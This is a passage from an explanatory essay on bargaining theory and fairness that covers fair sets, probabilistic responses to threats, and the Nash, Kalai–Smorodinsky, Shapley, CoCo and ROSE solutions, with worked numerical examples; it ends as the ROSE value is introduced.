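In the 2017 post series *Cooperative Oracles*, Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, extended Yudkowsky's idea to games with any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The set may include outcomes in which it exploits another player. The bargaining procedure keeps only the outcomes that are in every player's fair set, then arbitrarily picks one that is Pareto optimal among them.

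The examples use a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q, she expects 2q − p and he expects 2p − q. Suppose each of them objects only to getting less than the other. Alice's fair set is then every outcome where p ≤ q, and Bob's is every outcome where q ≤ p. The sets overlap where p = q, and the best outcome in the overlap is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

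In the second example, each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. For every unit that a player falls below 1.1, it requires the other to fall at least 0.1 below 0.8. Alice therefore accepts an outcome only if

0.8 − (2p − q) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p))

which simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. Bob's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both has p = q = 23/30, so each player gets 23/30, or about 0.77. This is the step-down procedure again, with s = 1/10. Armstrong's rule would have given each player 0.8, and the penalty costs each of them a further 1/30.

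*Cooperative Oracles* ensures that two players' fair sets overlap by placing three requirements on the responses that a player finds acceptable.

- Whatever the other players do, the player has at least one acceptable response.
- Any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable.
- The acceptable responses do not jump suddenly when the other players' strategies change slightly. For example, Alice can't insist on cooperating fully if Bob cooperates at least 90% of the time and not at all if he cooperates any less. To meet the requirement, she would have to find every probability of cooperating acceptable when he is at exactly 90%.

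The proof maps each combination of strategies, one for each player, to all the combinations of acceptable responses to it. Under these requirements, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one combination is among the acceptable responses to itself. Every player finds its own strategy in that combination acceptable, so the outcome is in every fair set. To find a Pareto optimal outcome, the proof keeps the shared outcomes that are best for the first player, then those among them that are best for the second player, and so on. The requirements ensure that a best outcome exists at each step.

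The proof doesn't guarantee that the players will gain anything. If neither player ever finds cooperation acceptable, their fair sets overlap only at mutual betrayal.

The fair sets in the second example also leave Alice open to a loss. If Bob never cooperates, her condition still allows her to cooperate with a probability of up to 23/70, or about a third. At that limit, she would expect about −0.33 and he would expect about 0.66. He still gets less than the 0.8 she thinks he deserves, so her condition holds, but she would do better by betraying him. She can prevent this by also requiring that her own expected payoff be at least zero, which means p can be at most 2q.

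The arbitrary choice among Pareto optimal outcomes causes more trouble. In the third example, Bob always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as he cooperates. Alice can then cooperate with any probability. A higher probability is better for Bob and worse for her, so every outcome is Pareto optimal and the procedure doesn't determine which one they get.

A later post in *Cooperative Oracles* shows that a bystander can have the same effect. Suppose a third player has no choices to make but wants Alice's and Bob's total payoff to be as low as possible. Whatever helps both of them now hurts the third player, so even mutual betrayal counts as Pareto optimal. The post's solution is for Alice and Bob to settle their outcome without considering players whose actions don't affect them. But a commenter pointed out that this fails if the third player can give either Alice or Bob a tiny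 bonus, because its actions then affect them. According to the reply, the researchers had not found a way to deal with this, and Garrabrant later wrote that he didn't intend to return to the subject.

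## Using the rule against threats

Most of the responders described so far risked only missing out on a gain. A blackmailer offers no gain. He demands money and, if he doesn't get it, does something that hurts the responder and usually leaves him worse off too. If she always pays, she attracts blackmailers, and if she never pays, she suffers the full harm whenever somebody threatens her anyway. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) proposes that she use the acceptance rule, giving in some of the time but too rarely for the threat to be worth making.

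### The limit on concessions

Suppose the threatener gains g if the responder concedes, pays c to carry out the threat if she refuses, and gets 0 if he never threatens her. In the general formula, d is then g, r is −c and f is 0, so the probability p that she concedes has to satisfy

p < c/(g + c)

If g is 10 and c is 1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. At that rate he gains 10 one time in eleven and loses 1 the other ten times, so he breaks even. If he loses nothing by carrying out the threat, the limit is zero and she should never concede, because even a small chance of getting 10 would make the threat worthwhile.

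This calculation applies to a threatener who always carries out his threats. If he carries them out only half the time, he loses 0.5 on average when she refuses, and the limit falls to about 5%. If he never carries them out, the limit is zero and she loses nothing by refusing.

Many threats also cost something to make. A kidnapper has to take a hostage before he can ask for a ransom. If taking the hostage costs him k whatever the responder does, the limit rises to (c + k)/(g + c), which is 18% when k is 1. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) studied a government that decides how much to spend on making terrorist operations fail and whether to negotiate. They asked when it would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In the formula, such spending raises k, the kidnapper's cost per hostage, so the government could concede more often without making kidnapping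 profitable.

### The game of Chicken

Samin works through a game of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. The fair deal is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

Suppose the other driver commits to going straight. He gets 5 if the responder swerves and −100 if she doesn't, so her limit is (2 + 100)/(5 + 100) = 102/105, or about 97.1%. If she counted his fair payoff as 0 instead of 2, the limit would still be about 95%. Samin has her swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the 2 he would have expected from the coin toss.

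The responder expects 0.97 × (−1) − 0.03 × 100, or about −4. This is six points worse than the fair deal and three points worse than always swerving, but far better than the −100 she would get by never swerving. She has little room for error, because if she swerved 98% of the time, he would expect 2.9 and the threat would be worth making.

### Stones and boulders

Samin would have the responder do the same against a "stone" with "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose actions don't depend on hers. She can't change what this stone does, but if she always gave in to stones, other people would have a reason to act like stones or send them.

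A commenter on Samin's post objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should obviously swerve every time. Samin agreed that he would swerve for a boulder that nobody had set rolling to influence anyone, and said he had been thinking of a player with fixed behavior and known payoffs. Yudkowsky's greedy robot and poor harvest differ in the same way, in whether the responder's policy affects how many such obstacles she will meet.

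She often can't tell. Another commenter pointed out that a negotiator can send a boulder instead of becoming one. A company can have complaints handled by staff who have no authority to discuss terms and who keep their jobs by sending customers away with nothing. A third replied that whoever sends such a person and collects the benefit is the real player. That is true, but the customer sees only the employee, who really can't change the terms.

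If the responder always gives way to anything that looks natural, threateners will try to make their threats look natural. She therefore has to apply the limit to every obstacle that a threatener could convincingly imitate, including some that really are natural. In Chicken, she loses only about three points per natural boulder this way, because she still swerves 97% of the time. When the limit is 9%, she suffers nearly all the harm she could have avoided.

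A similar problem arises with people who aren't making threats. One commenter warned that it would go badly for anyone who ignored "threats" such as a bank's warning that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The commenter called such a warning a promise if carrying it out leaves the bank no worse off than never giving it. Samin accepted the distinction and added that agents who follow his policy pay their rent because the landlord would otherwise want the home for a tenant who pays.

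In the formula, such a landlord has a negative c. If he gains 1 by evicting a tenant, he profits even if she always refuses. No probability of refusal can deter him, so she may as well pay when paying is cheaper than moving. But this gives people who make threats a reason to claim that they would enjoy carrying them out. A bluffing bandit will say that he would just as happily kill the farmers and take everything.

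### When the threatener's payoffs are unknown

If the responder knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, Samin advises her never to give in. If she knows something, she can give in with a probability low enough that she is certain he can't expect to gain from the threat. Suppose she knows that he would gain between 5 and 10 if she gave in and lose between 1 and 5 if he carried out the threat. She has to assume the largest gain and the smallest loss, so her limit is 1/11. If she knew that he had the smallest gain and the largest loss, it would be 1/2.

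She can't solve this by asking him, because he could lie. In the example where g is 10 and c is 1, he could pretend that he would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. She would then concede up to half the time, and he would expect to gain up to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 from a threat that should have earned him nothing. A threatener facing an ordinary victim wants to seem to have little to lose, because the victim will doubt a threat that would hurt him to carry out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, described the threatener's problem as making the threat plausible, and his techniques included binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. Against a victim who uses the acceptance rule, a threatener does best if he seems certain to carry out the threat and to suffer badly from it.

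Economists and computer scientists study this kind of deception in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks his best response. Here the responder is the leader, because she fixes her policy first. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers a leader who must learn the follower's payoffs. The follower can always compute, in reasonable time, which false payoffs will lead her to make the commitment that is best for him. A responder who estimates c from a threatener's past behavior is in a similar position if the threatener knows she is watching.

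*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) models a leader who publishes a menu of strategies, one for each type of follower, and a follower who tells her which type he is. The leader may choose a strategy that is worse for her against one type to discourage other types from imitating it. A responder who can only concede or refuse has fewer options. Every threatener prefers a higher chance of concession, so all of them would claim to be the type that gets the highest chance. Unless the responder can check their claims, she has to concede to all of them with the same probability, which must be low enough to deter the threatener with the most to gain.

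### Whether never conceding is better

As with unfair demands, the acceptance rule does better than flat refusal only when someone makes the threat anyway. How much better depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying it out. Suppose he gains 10 if his target concedes, and she loses 10 by conceding but 100 if he carries out the threat.

| Cost to the threatener of carrying it out | Limit on conceding | Responder expects at the limit | Responder expects if she never concedes |
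|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | 9% | −92 | −100 |
| 10 | 50% | −55 | −100 |
| 100 | 91% | −18 | −100 |

Compared with never conceding, the rule greatly reduces her losses when the threat would be a disaster for both sides, as in Chicken. When carrying out the threat would cause only a small loss, the rule reduces her losses by only about 8%, so she would do better never to concede if that reduced the number of threats by more than 8%. With a loss of 100, never conceding would have to prevent more than 82% of threats to be the better policy.

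A flat refusal to pay probably does prevent some threats, because it is easier to recognize than a calculated chance of paying. A single payment exposes a responder who claims that she never pays, but an outsider would have to watch several hundred cases to tell a 9% chance of paying from a 12% chance. The difference matters because a threat is profitable at 12% but not at 9%.

A case from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on one form of logical decision theory, is useful for testing this. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and his victim. He can start a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. If he predicts perfectly, a victim who would refuse never hears from him. If he wrongly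 expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs her $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 she would lose every time if she were known to pay. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she should pay. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, but its argument needs a rate above 0.1%.)

The paper considers only paying and refusing. Under the acceptance rule, the victim could pay up to 99.9% of the time, because the blackmailer would lose so much if she refused. She would then lose about $2,000 on average each time he started the program. If he still started it only 0.09% of the time, her average loss would be less than $2, compared with $900 for a victim who always refuses. But he would hold back only if he could distinguish a victim who pays 99.9% of the time from one who always pays. If he couldn't, he would blackmail her every time, and she would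 lose more on average than if she had always paid or always refused.

A policy of never conceding also depends on the threatener noticing it. *Iran and FDT*, an essay on LessWrong, describes Iran's dealings with the United States as the closest real example of a state that refuses to give in. The essay attributes heavy losses from sanctions and bombing to this posture, and says each new American administration may convince itself that Iran will give in. It also says Iran's adversaries have real interests in its nuclear program, so selective concessions could have been better for both sides. This is weak evidence about a deliberate policy, because the essay traces Iran's refusals to domestic politics and nobody knows what would have happened if Iran had conceded. A comment on the essay argues that functional decision theory recommends refusing only when the threatener can predict the agent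 well and acts on the prediction, which the commenter thinks is almost never the case.

### Mistaken estimates and repeated threats

The responder loses more by overestimating c than by underestimating it. Suppose she believes that c is 1 and concedes 9% of the time, but c is really 0.5. The threatener then expects to gain about 0.45 from each threat, and so does anyone else in his position. If she instead believes that c is 0.5 when it is really 1, she concedes a little under 5% of the time when she could have conceded 9%. With the losses in the table, she loses about four more points per threat than she had to, but threats remain unprofitable.

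It is also easy to overestimate c, because carrying out a threat can benefit the threatener through its effect on people who are watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members who win respect by going through with their threats, although it considers damage to the threatener's reputation more likely in most cases. In *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), the players have a third option, Nuke, which gives both −100. The post quotes Yudkowsky's view that an agent gains nothing by being able to respond to threats, so when someone threatens to use this option, it should behave like a rock, which nobody has a reason to threaten. The post replies that a threatener might nuke the occasional rock to keep his other victims convinced that they should surrender. If he gains more from their payments than he loses from the nuke, his c is negative and refusals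 won't stop him. A commenter on Samin's post made the same point about governments, which have a reason to punish one offender to deter the rest.

The threatener's gain is just as easy to underestimate. A blackmailer who is paid $1,000 still has the documents and can come back next month, so g has to include everything he could collect later. He may also repeat a threat several times before carrying it out. If the target makes a new random draw each time, then, as with repeated demands, a 9% chance of conceding to each threat becomes about a 61% chance of conceding at least once in ten attempts.

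Kidnappings provide some evidence of how much concessions encourage further threats. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that conceded at different rates. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. These governments weren't conceding at a calculated rate, so the estimates don't rule out that rarer concessions would be safe. They do suggest that kidnappers respond to what earlier kidnappers obtained, so a responder who concedes too often also endangers other people.

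Refusing to give in to threats can also harm hostages. According to New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, France's move towards a policy of no concessions in 2010 led to more deaths among French hostages. Twelve of the 16 in its database died after a failed attempt that year to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by Al-Qaeda. Some of the danger came from the rescues, since one in five attempts to free hostages from jihadist groups ended in the hostage's death.

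## Bargaining solutions that could supply the fair share

The acceptance rule determines how often a responder should refuse an unfair demand, but not which demands are unfair. Until now, the fair share of $10 has simply been $5. Economists have several formulas that pick one division of any surplus, provided that the parties agree on which outcomes are possible and on what each would get without a deal. (They may dispute the second point too. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish what a party gets while there is no deal from what it could get by walking away.)

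If each party's utility is proportional to money, the main formulas all give an equal split. They give different splits when one party is more averse to risk. Suppose the demander and the responder have $100 to divide. The demander's utility is linear, so he values $100 twice as much as $50. The responder's utility is the square root of the money, so $100 is worth 10 to her and $25 is worth 5. She would therefore be as happy with a certain $25 as with a coin toss for $100, while he would want $50 to give up the toss.

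### The Nash solution

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) recommends the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' utility gains over the disagreement point. If the responder gets y dollars, the product is (100 − y)√y, which is highest when the responder gets $33.33 and the demander gets $66.67.

Nash derived the formula from conditions that economists now usually list as four axioms:

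- **Efficiency.** The solution is on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utility.
- **Rescaling.** Multiplying one party's utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which outcome is chosen.
- **Independence.** If some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available, it remains the choice.

The proof begins by rescaling both utilities so that the outcome with the highest product is worth 1 to each party. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) could give a product above the maximum of 1. Nash then adds options until the set is symmetric, without letting any total exceed 2. Efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1) to be the solution for the larger set. Independence means it remains the solution when the extra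 options are removed.

The responder gets less because she is less willing to risk losing the deal. Starting from $50 each, another dollar would raise his utility by 2%, while losing it would lower hers by 1%. He would accept almost a 2% risk of no deal to get that dollar, and she would accept only about a 1% risk to keep it. When he gets $66.67 and she gets $33.33, a dollar changes each one's utility by about 1.5%. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also finds that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, using a model where each player chooses how tough to be and toughness can prevent a deal.

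The Nash solution plausibly describes how two skilled bargainers would divide the money, but it is less convincing as an account of fairness. If being poor makes the responder avoid risk, the solution gives her a smaller share as a result.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

*Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010) dates the first serious challenge to Nash's solution to the mid-1970s, when economists introduced two rivals. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed one of them. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The demander could get at most 100 units of utility and the responder at most 10, so the condition is

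(100 − y)/100 = √y/10

She gets $38.20 and he gets $61.80, and both reach about 62% of their maximum.

Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that the two solutions share the first three axioms and differ over the fourth. Nash's is the only solution that satisfies those three and independence, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies them and monotonicity. Suppose Alice's maximum payoff stays the same, but for every payoff she might get, Bob can now get at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that Bob not end up with less.

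The Nash solution can leave a player worse off when that player's opportunities improve. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose outcomes worth (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), with Alice's payoff first, or any lottery among them. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If an outcome worth (100, 70) becomes available, the solution moves there and Bob loses five points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would instead raise both payoffs from 75 to about 77.

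The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has an equally awkward problem because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a new rule caps the responder's share at $50 of the $100. Her original share of $38.20 is still allowed, but her maximum utility falls from 10 to about 7.1, which reduces her share to $26.79. Nash's solution gives her $33.33 with or without the cap. A demander who faces a Kalai–Smorodinsky responder therefore has a reason to rule out generous offers before bargaining starts.

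### Equal utility and the choice of units

The *egalitarian solution* gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. Saglam credits John Rawls with recommending it and Kalai (1977) with deriving it from axioms. Kalai's paper, *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, also covers solutions that fix some other ratio between the gains. The egalitarian solution satisfies symmetry, independence and a stronger form of monotonicity, under which no expansion of the options can hurt anybody. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the idea to larger groups and shows that, given some other weak axioms, only solutions of this family are monotonic.

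The egalitarian solution violates the rescaling axiom. Doubling all of a person's utility numbers leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. The disagreement point supplies a natural zero for each person, but their choices don't determine a common unit. If the responder's utility is 10√y instead of √y, she still makes the same choices, but the egalitarian solution gives her a very different amount.

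| Method | Responder gets if her utility is √y | Responder gets if her utility is 10√y |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $38.20 | $38.20 |
| Egalitarian | $90.49 | $38.20 |
| Equal money | $50 | $50 |

The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in the last column only because both parties' maximum is then 100.

In Nash's example, two people barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. We can't conclude from this that Bill got the better deal, because multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would make his gain 50 without changing the trade.

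The egalitarian solution requires deciding how much of one person's utility equals a given amount of another's. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* thought that people manage this because they are similar enough to imagine being in each other's position, and because they can use dollars as a rough substitute for utility. The commenter added that a dollar may still matter more to one person than to another. Two agents with very different minds would have less basis for this comparison.

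An equal split of money avoids comparing the players' utilities by ignoring utility. This puts it outside the usual theory, in which a bargaining solution may depend on the available outcomes only through their utilities, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* explains. De Clippel (2009) points out that most other branches of economics don't work this way. He restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods and lotteries, but to recover Nash's result he must add an axiom that preferences over impossible outcomes don't matter.

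### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, starts from what each group of players could earn without the others. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which joining raises the group's total. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of this amount over every order in which they could join. With n players, where v(S) is what group S can earn, player i gets

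φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of players in it. In the ultimatum game, whoever joins second adds $10 and whoever joins first adds nothing, so each player's value is $5. Yudkowsky gave this as one possible reason to consider $5 fair.

With a third player, the result can differ from an equal split. Suppose a second buyer in the used car example values the car at $7,000. The seller and the first buyer can still gain $3,000 together, while the seller and the second buyer can gain $2,000. Averaging what each player adds to the total gain over the six possible orders of joining gives the seller $1,833, the first buyer $833 and the second buyer $333. The second buyer gets paid without getting the car because his presence strengthens the seller's position.

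Four axioms lead to this formula: the players share the whole total, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a player's value in two games combined is the sum of the values in each. Proponents of rival solutions usually attack the last axiom, additivity, because it is mathematically convenient but has no obvious connection to fairness. Another objection is that the seller and the first buyer could exclude the second buyer and keep his $333.

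The formula also assumes that the players can transfer utility to each other one for one. In the $100 example, this holds only if they treat dollars as the common unit, in which case each gets $50. For two people whose utility is money, the Shapley value and Nash's solution always give the same split. *Unifying Bargaining*, a short series on the Alignment Forum, aims to prove a more general equivalence that also includes a solution called the CoCo value.

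### Applying the acceptance rule to the $100

Suppose the responder thinks an equal split of the money is fair, while the demander sincerely thinks Nash's solution is fair and so demands $66.67. Under her standard he should get $50, so the limit on her acceptance probability is 50/66.67, or 75%. If he instead thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair, he demands $61.80 and the limit is about 81%. At these limits, her expected payoff is $25 in the first case and about $31 in the second.

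The dollar amounts work here only because the demander's utility is linear. Suppose instead that he has square-root utility and she believes in Nash's solution. She thinks he deserves $33.33, and he demands $50. Calculated in dollars, the limit on her acceptance probability would be 67%, but in his utility it is √33.33/√50, or about 82%. If she used dollars, she would refuse far more often than necessary, because a risk-averse demander dislikes the risk of refusal as well as the lower average payoff.

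### Lying about preferences

Every solution that depends on utilities gives people a reason to misreport them. In the original $100 example, a responder who pretends to have linear utility raises her share under Nash's solution from $33.33 to $50. The same lie gains her $11.80 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, the proof Yudkowsky was answering, shows that a better formula can't solve this problem. Armstrong assumed only that the rule always picks an outcome on the Pareto frontier and treats symmetric cases symmetrically. His proof uses two bargaining problems in which the rule can choose a single option or a lottery.

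In the first problem, the options are worth (0, 100), (95, 95), (100, 0), (60, 60) and (55, 55) to Alice and Bob. An honest report leads to (95, 95). Bob instead claims this option is worth only 40 to him, so the rule treats it as (95, 40). If the rule then picks any lottery between (0, 100) and the disputed option, Bob's true payoff is more than 95. For example, a rule that equalized the reported utilities would give each party a reported 61, but Bob's true payoff would be about 97. To give him no reason to lie, the rule has to choose either the disputed option or a lottery between it and (100, 0).

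In the second problem, the options are worth (0, 100), (55, 55), (100, 0), (40, 60) and (60, 40), and honest reports lead to (55, 55). Alice claims that the fourth option is worth 60 to her and the fifth is worth 95. Her false report produces the same list of numbers as Bob's did. Since the rule depends only on the reports, it has to choose the fifth option or a lottery between it and (100, 0). Alice's true payoff is then at least 60, more than the 55 she would get by being honest, so preventing Bob's lie has made hers profitable.

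Armstrong gives the example of tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, a rule that the proof does not cover. Neither party can gain by lying under this rule, but in the first problem each expects only 50 instead of 95. In *Lying in negotiations*, he suggested that only variants of this rule seem to remove the incentive to lie, and that they leave little to gain from trade.

The proof shows only that somebody can profit from a lie in some situation. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) argues that the problem is as severe as it could be. Under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a liar who knows the other party's preferences can get any option that both prefer to no deal. The liar claims that every other such option would leave him worse off than no deal, and adjusts his other reports where the formula requires it. If both parties lie like this,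 they usually end up with no deal. Armstrong suggests possible remedies, including inspecting the other party's code or history, hiding one's own preferences, and dealing with many partners, because a lie that works on one may fail on another.

An equal split of a known sum of money gives nobody a reason to lie about their utilities, since it doesn't use them. This doesn't contradict Armstrong's theorem, because the same method would often miss the Pareto frontier if applied to an arbitrary set of options. In a car sale, the sum isn't known, and the size of the surplus depends on what the parties say the car is worth to them.

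### When neither side knows the other's valuation

The best-known result in economics on this problem, from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), concerns sales like that one, where the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap and every value in each range is possible, no procedure without an outside subsidy can simultaneously make honesty an equilibrium, let both parties expect at least to break even, and produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more.

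When both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy must be at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It completes about 56% of the worthwhile sales but captures about 84% of the possible gain, because the sales it completes are the most valuable ones.

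One such procedure is for both parties to name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average. In equilibrium, the seller names two-thirds of her valuation plus 1/4 of the range of possible valuations, and the buyer names two-thirds of his plus 1/12 of the range. Suppose car valuations range from $0 to $10,000. A seller with a valuation of $5,000 asks $5,833, a buyer with a valuation of $8,000 offers $6,167, and they trade at $6,000. A buyer with a valuation of $7,000 would offer only $5,500, so he and the seller wouldn't trade, even though a sale would create $2,000 of surplus.

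A commenter on Armstrong's first post called his theorem a special case of Myerson and Satterthwaite's, but the two rest on different assumptions. Armstrong's liar knows the other party's preferences, and his proof doesn't require that both parties expect to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also has exceptions. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on assuming that a person's valuation of the object doesn't vary with wealth or risk. With enough risk aversion, efficient trade becomes possible.

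### What the acceptance rule gives up

A commenter on *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* took Armstrong's argument to imply that agents shouldn't insist on reaching the Pareto frontier. The acceptance rule gives up some deals so that a demander gains nothing by arguing for whichever solution favors him. It gives up no deals when the parties share a standard of fairness and know each other's payoffs, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders lose some sales even when both play their best strategies.

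The rule doesn't protect a responder who believes a lie about the demander's preferences or the size of the surplus. She can avoid being misled by choosing a fairness standard that uses only facts she can check, which is a practical argument for splitting the money equally when both parties can see the total.

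## Whether fairness can be defined without a shared baseline

The bargaining solutions in the last section all start from a disagreement point that both parties accept. But one party can often change what the other gets if they fail to agree. If fair shares depend on the disagreement point, a demander can raise his own by making disagreement worse for the responder.

### Threats that move the disagreement point

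Suppose the demander and the responder are dividing $10, which both value dollar for dollar. If neither gets anything without a deal, the fair split is $5 each. Now suppose the demander can damage the responder's property at no cost to himself, so that she would lose $4 if they failed to agree. The gain from agreeing rises to $14, or $7 each. He gets his disagreement payoff of zero plus $7, and she gets −$4 plus $7, which is $3.

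In general, if the total is T and disagreement would give him a and her b, he gets (T + a − b)/2. Every extra dollar of harm he can threaten to do to her raises his share by 50 cents, and he never has to carry out the threat.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to situations like this. Each party first commits to a threat, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. Nash's solution then gives the division. Suppose the demander can destroy $4 of the responder's property at a cost of $1 to himself, and she can destroy $3 of his at a cost of $2 to herself.

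| Who threatens | Disagreement payoffs (his, hers) | Demander gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0, $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Only the demander | −$1, −$4 | $6.50 | $3.50 |
| Only the responder | −$3, −$2 | $4.50 | $5.50 |
| Both | −$4, −$6 | $6.00 | $4.00 |

Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and he gets $6. A threat is worth making whenever it would hurt the other party more than the one making it. It must also be binding, since carrying it out would cost him a dollar.

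A different bargaining formula wouldn't help her. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that three earlier papers based theories of variable threats on Nash's solution, the egalitarian solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, respectively. All three theories give the same answer when the parties can pay each other in money they value dollar for dollar.

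The acceptance rule protects her only if she picks the right baseline. If she calculates the fair split from the disagreement point created by his costless $4 threat, she will consider $7 fair for him and always accept that demand. If she instead sets his fair share at the $5 he would have got without the threat, she accepts that demand at most 5/7 of the time, and he gains nothing by threatening her.

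### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai propose a single formula, the cooperative-competitive value or *CoCo value*, for any two-player game in which the players can pay each other. An outcome with payoffs A and B can be separated into a shared part, worth (A + B)/2 to each player, and a competitive part, worth (A − B)/2 to the first player and the negative of that to the second. The players choose the outcome with the largest shared part. One then pays the other according to who would win the competitive part if each tried only to get ahead.

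The usual example has two hot-dog sellers, Alice and Bob, who can each work at a beach or an airport. The beach has twice as many customers as the airport, Alice sells twice as much as Bob, and each earns half as much when they work in the same place. Payoff pairs list Alice's earnings first.

| | Bob at the beach | Bob at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice at the beach** | $100, $50 | $200, $50 |
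| **Alice at the airport** | $100, $100 | $50, $25 |

Alice and Bob earn the most in total, $250, when she takes the beach and he takes the airport. An equal split would give each $125. If they only wanted to get ahead of each other, both would go to the beach and Alice would lead by $50, so she gets $25 more than an equal share and he gets $25 less. Alice ends up with $150 and Bob with $100, which means she pays him $50 to go to the airport.

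Suppose Bob now builds a device that can do $100 of damage to Alice's cart wherever she is, at no gain or loss to himself. In the competitive part he would use it, which turns her $50 lead into a $50 deficit. She now gets $100 and he gets $150, so he gains $50 without ever using the device. Diffractor's LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives a larger case, in which the power to do $1,000 of harm earns a payment of $500. If everyone divided gains this way, everyone would have a reason to invent ways to do more harm.

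Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from a set of axioms. According to the post, the axiom that a player never loses by having more options must be dropped. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car has no steering wheel wins, but if the car is given one, the opponent can then demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

The post suggests that the disagreement point should instead be an equilibrium, meaning what the players would really do if the talks failed and each looked after its own interests. This would preferably be a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, as long as neither gains by ignoring it. Bob's device then no longer helps him, because he has no reason of his own to use it.

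A game can have several equilibria, which can lead to different splits. The hot-dog game has one at every combination except both sellers at the airport. If the sellers split the remaining gain equally, Alice gets $150 when the disagreement point is both at the beach, $125 when only Bob is there, and $200 when only Alice is. The proposal is also very sensitive to small changes. If Bob got even one cent's worth of enjoyment from using the device, he would use it whenever talks failed, and his share would rise by about $50 with both sellers at the beach as the disagreement point.

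Commenters on the post raised two further problems. When the parties reach an agreement, nobody observes what would have happened without one, so the parties can dispute the disagreement point forever. Also, an agent that can choose any policy could choose to drive straight ahead in Chicken if bargaining fails. The threat that the post wanted to exclude would then accurately describe what happens without an agreement.

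### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a solution that avoids this sensitivity, the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. It averages the results of two imaginary games, called initiative games, each with a different player moving first.

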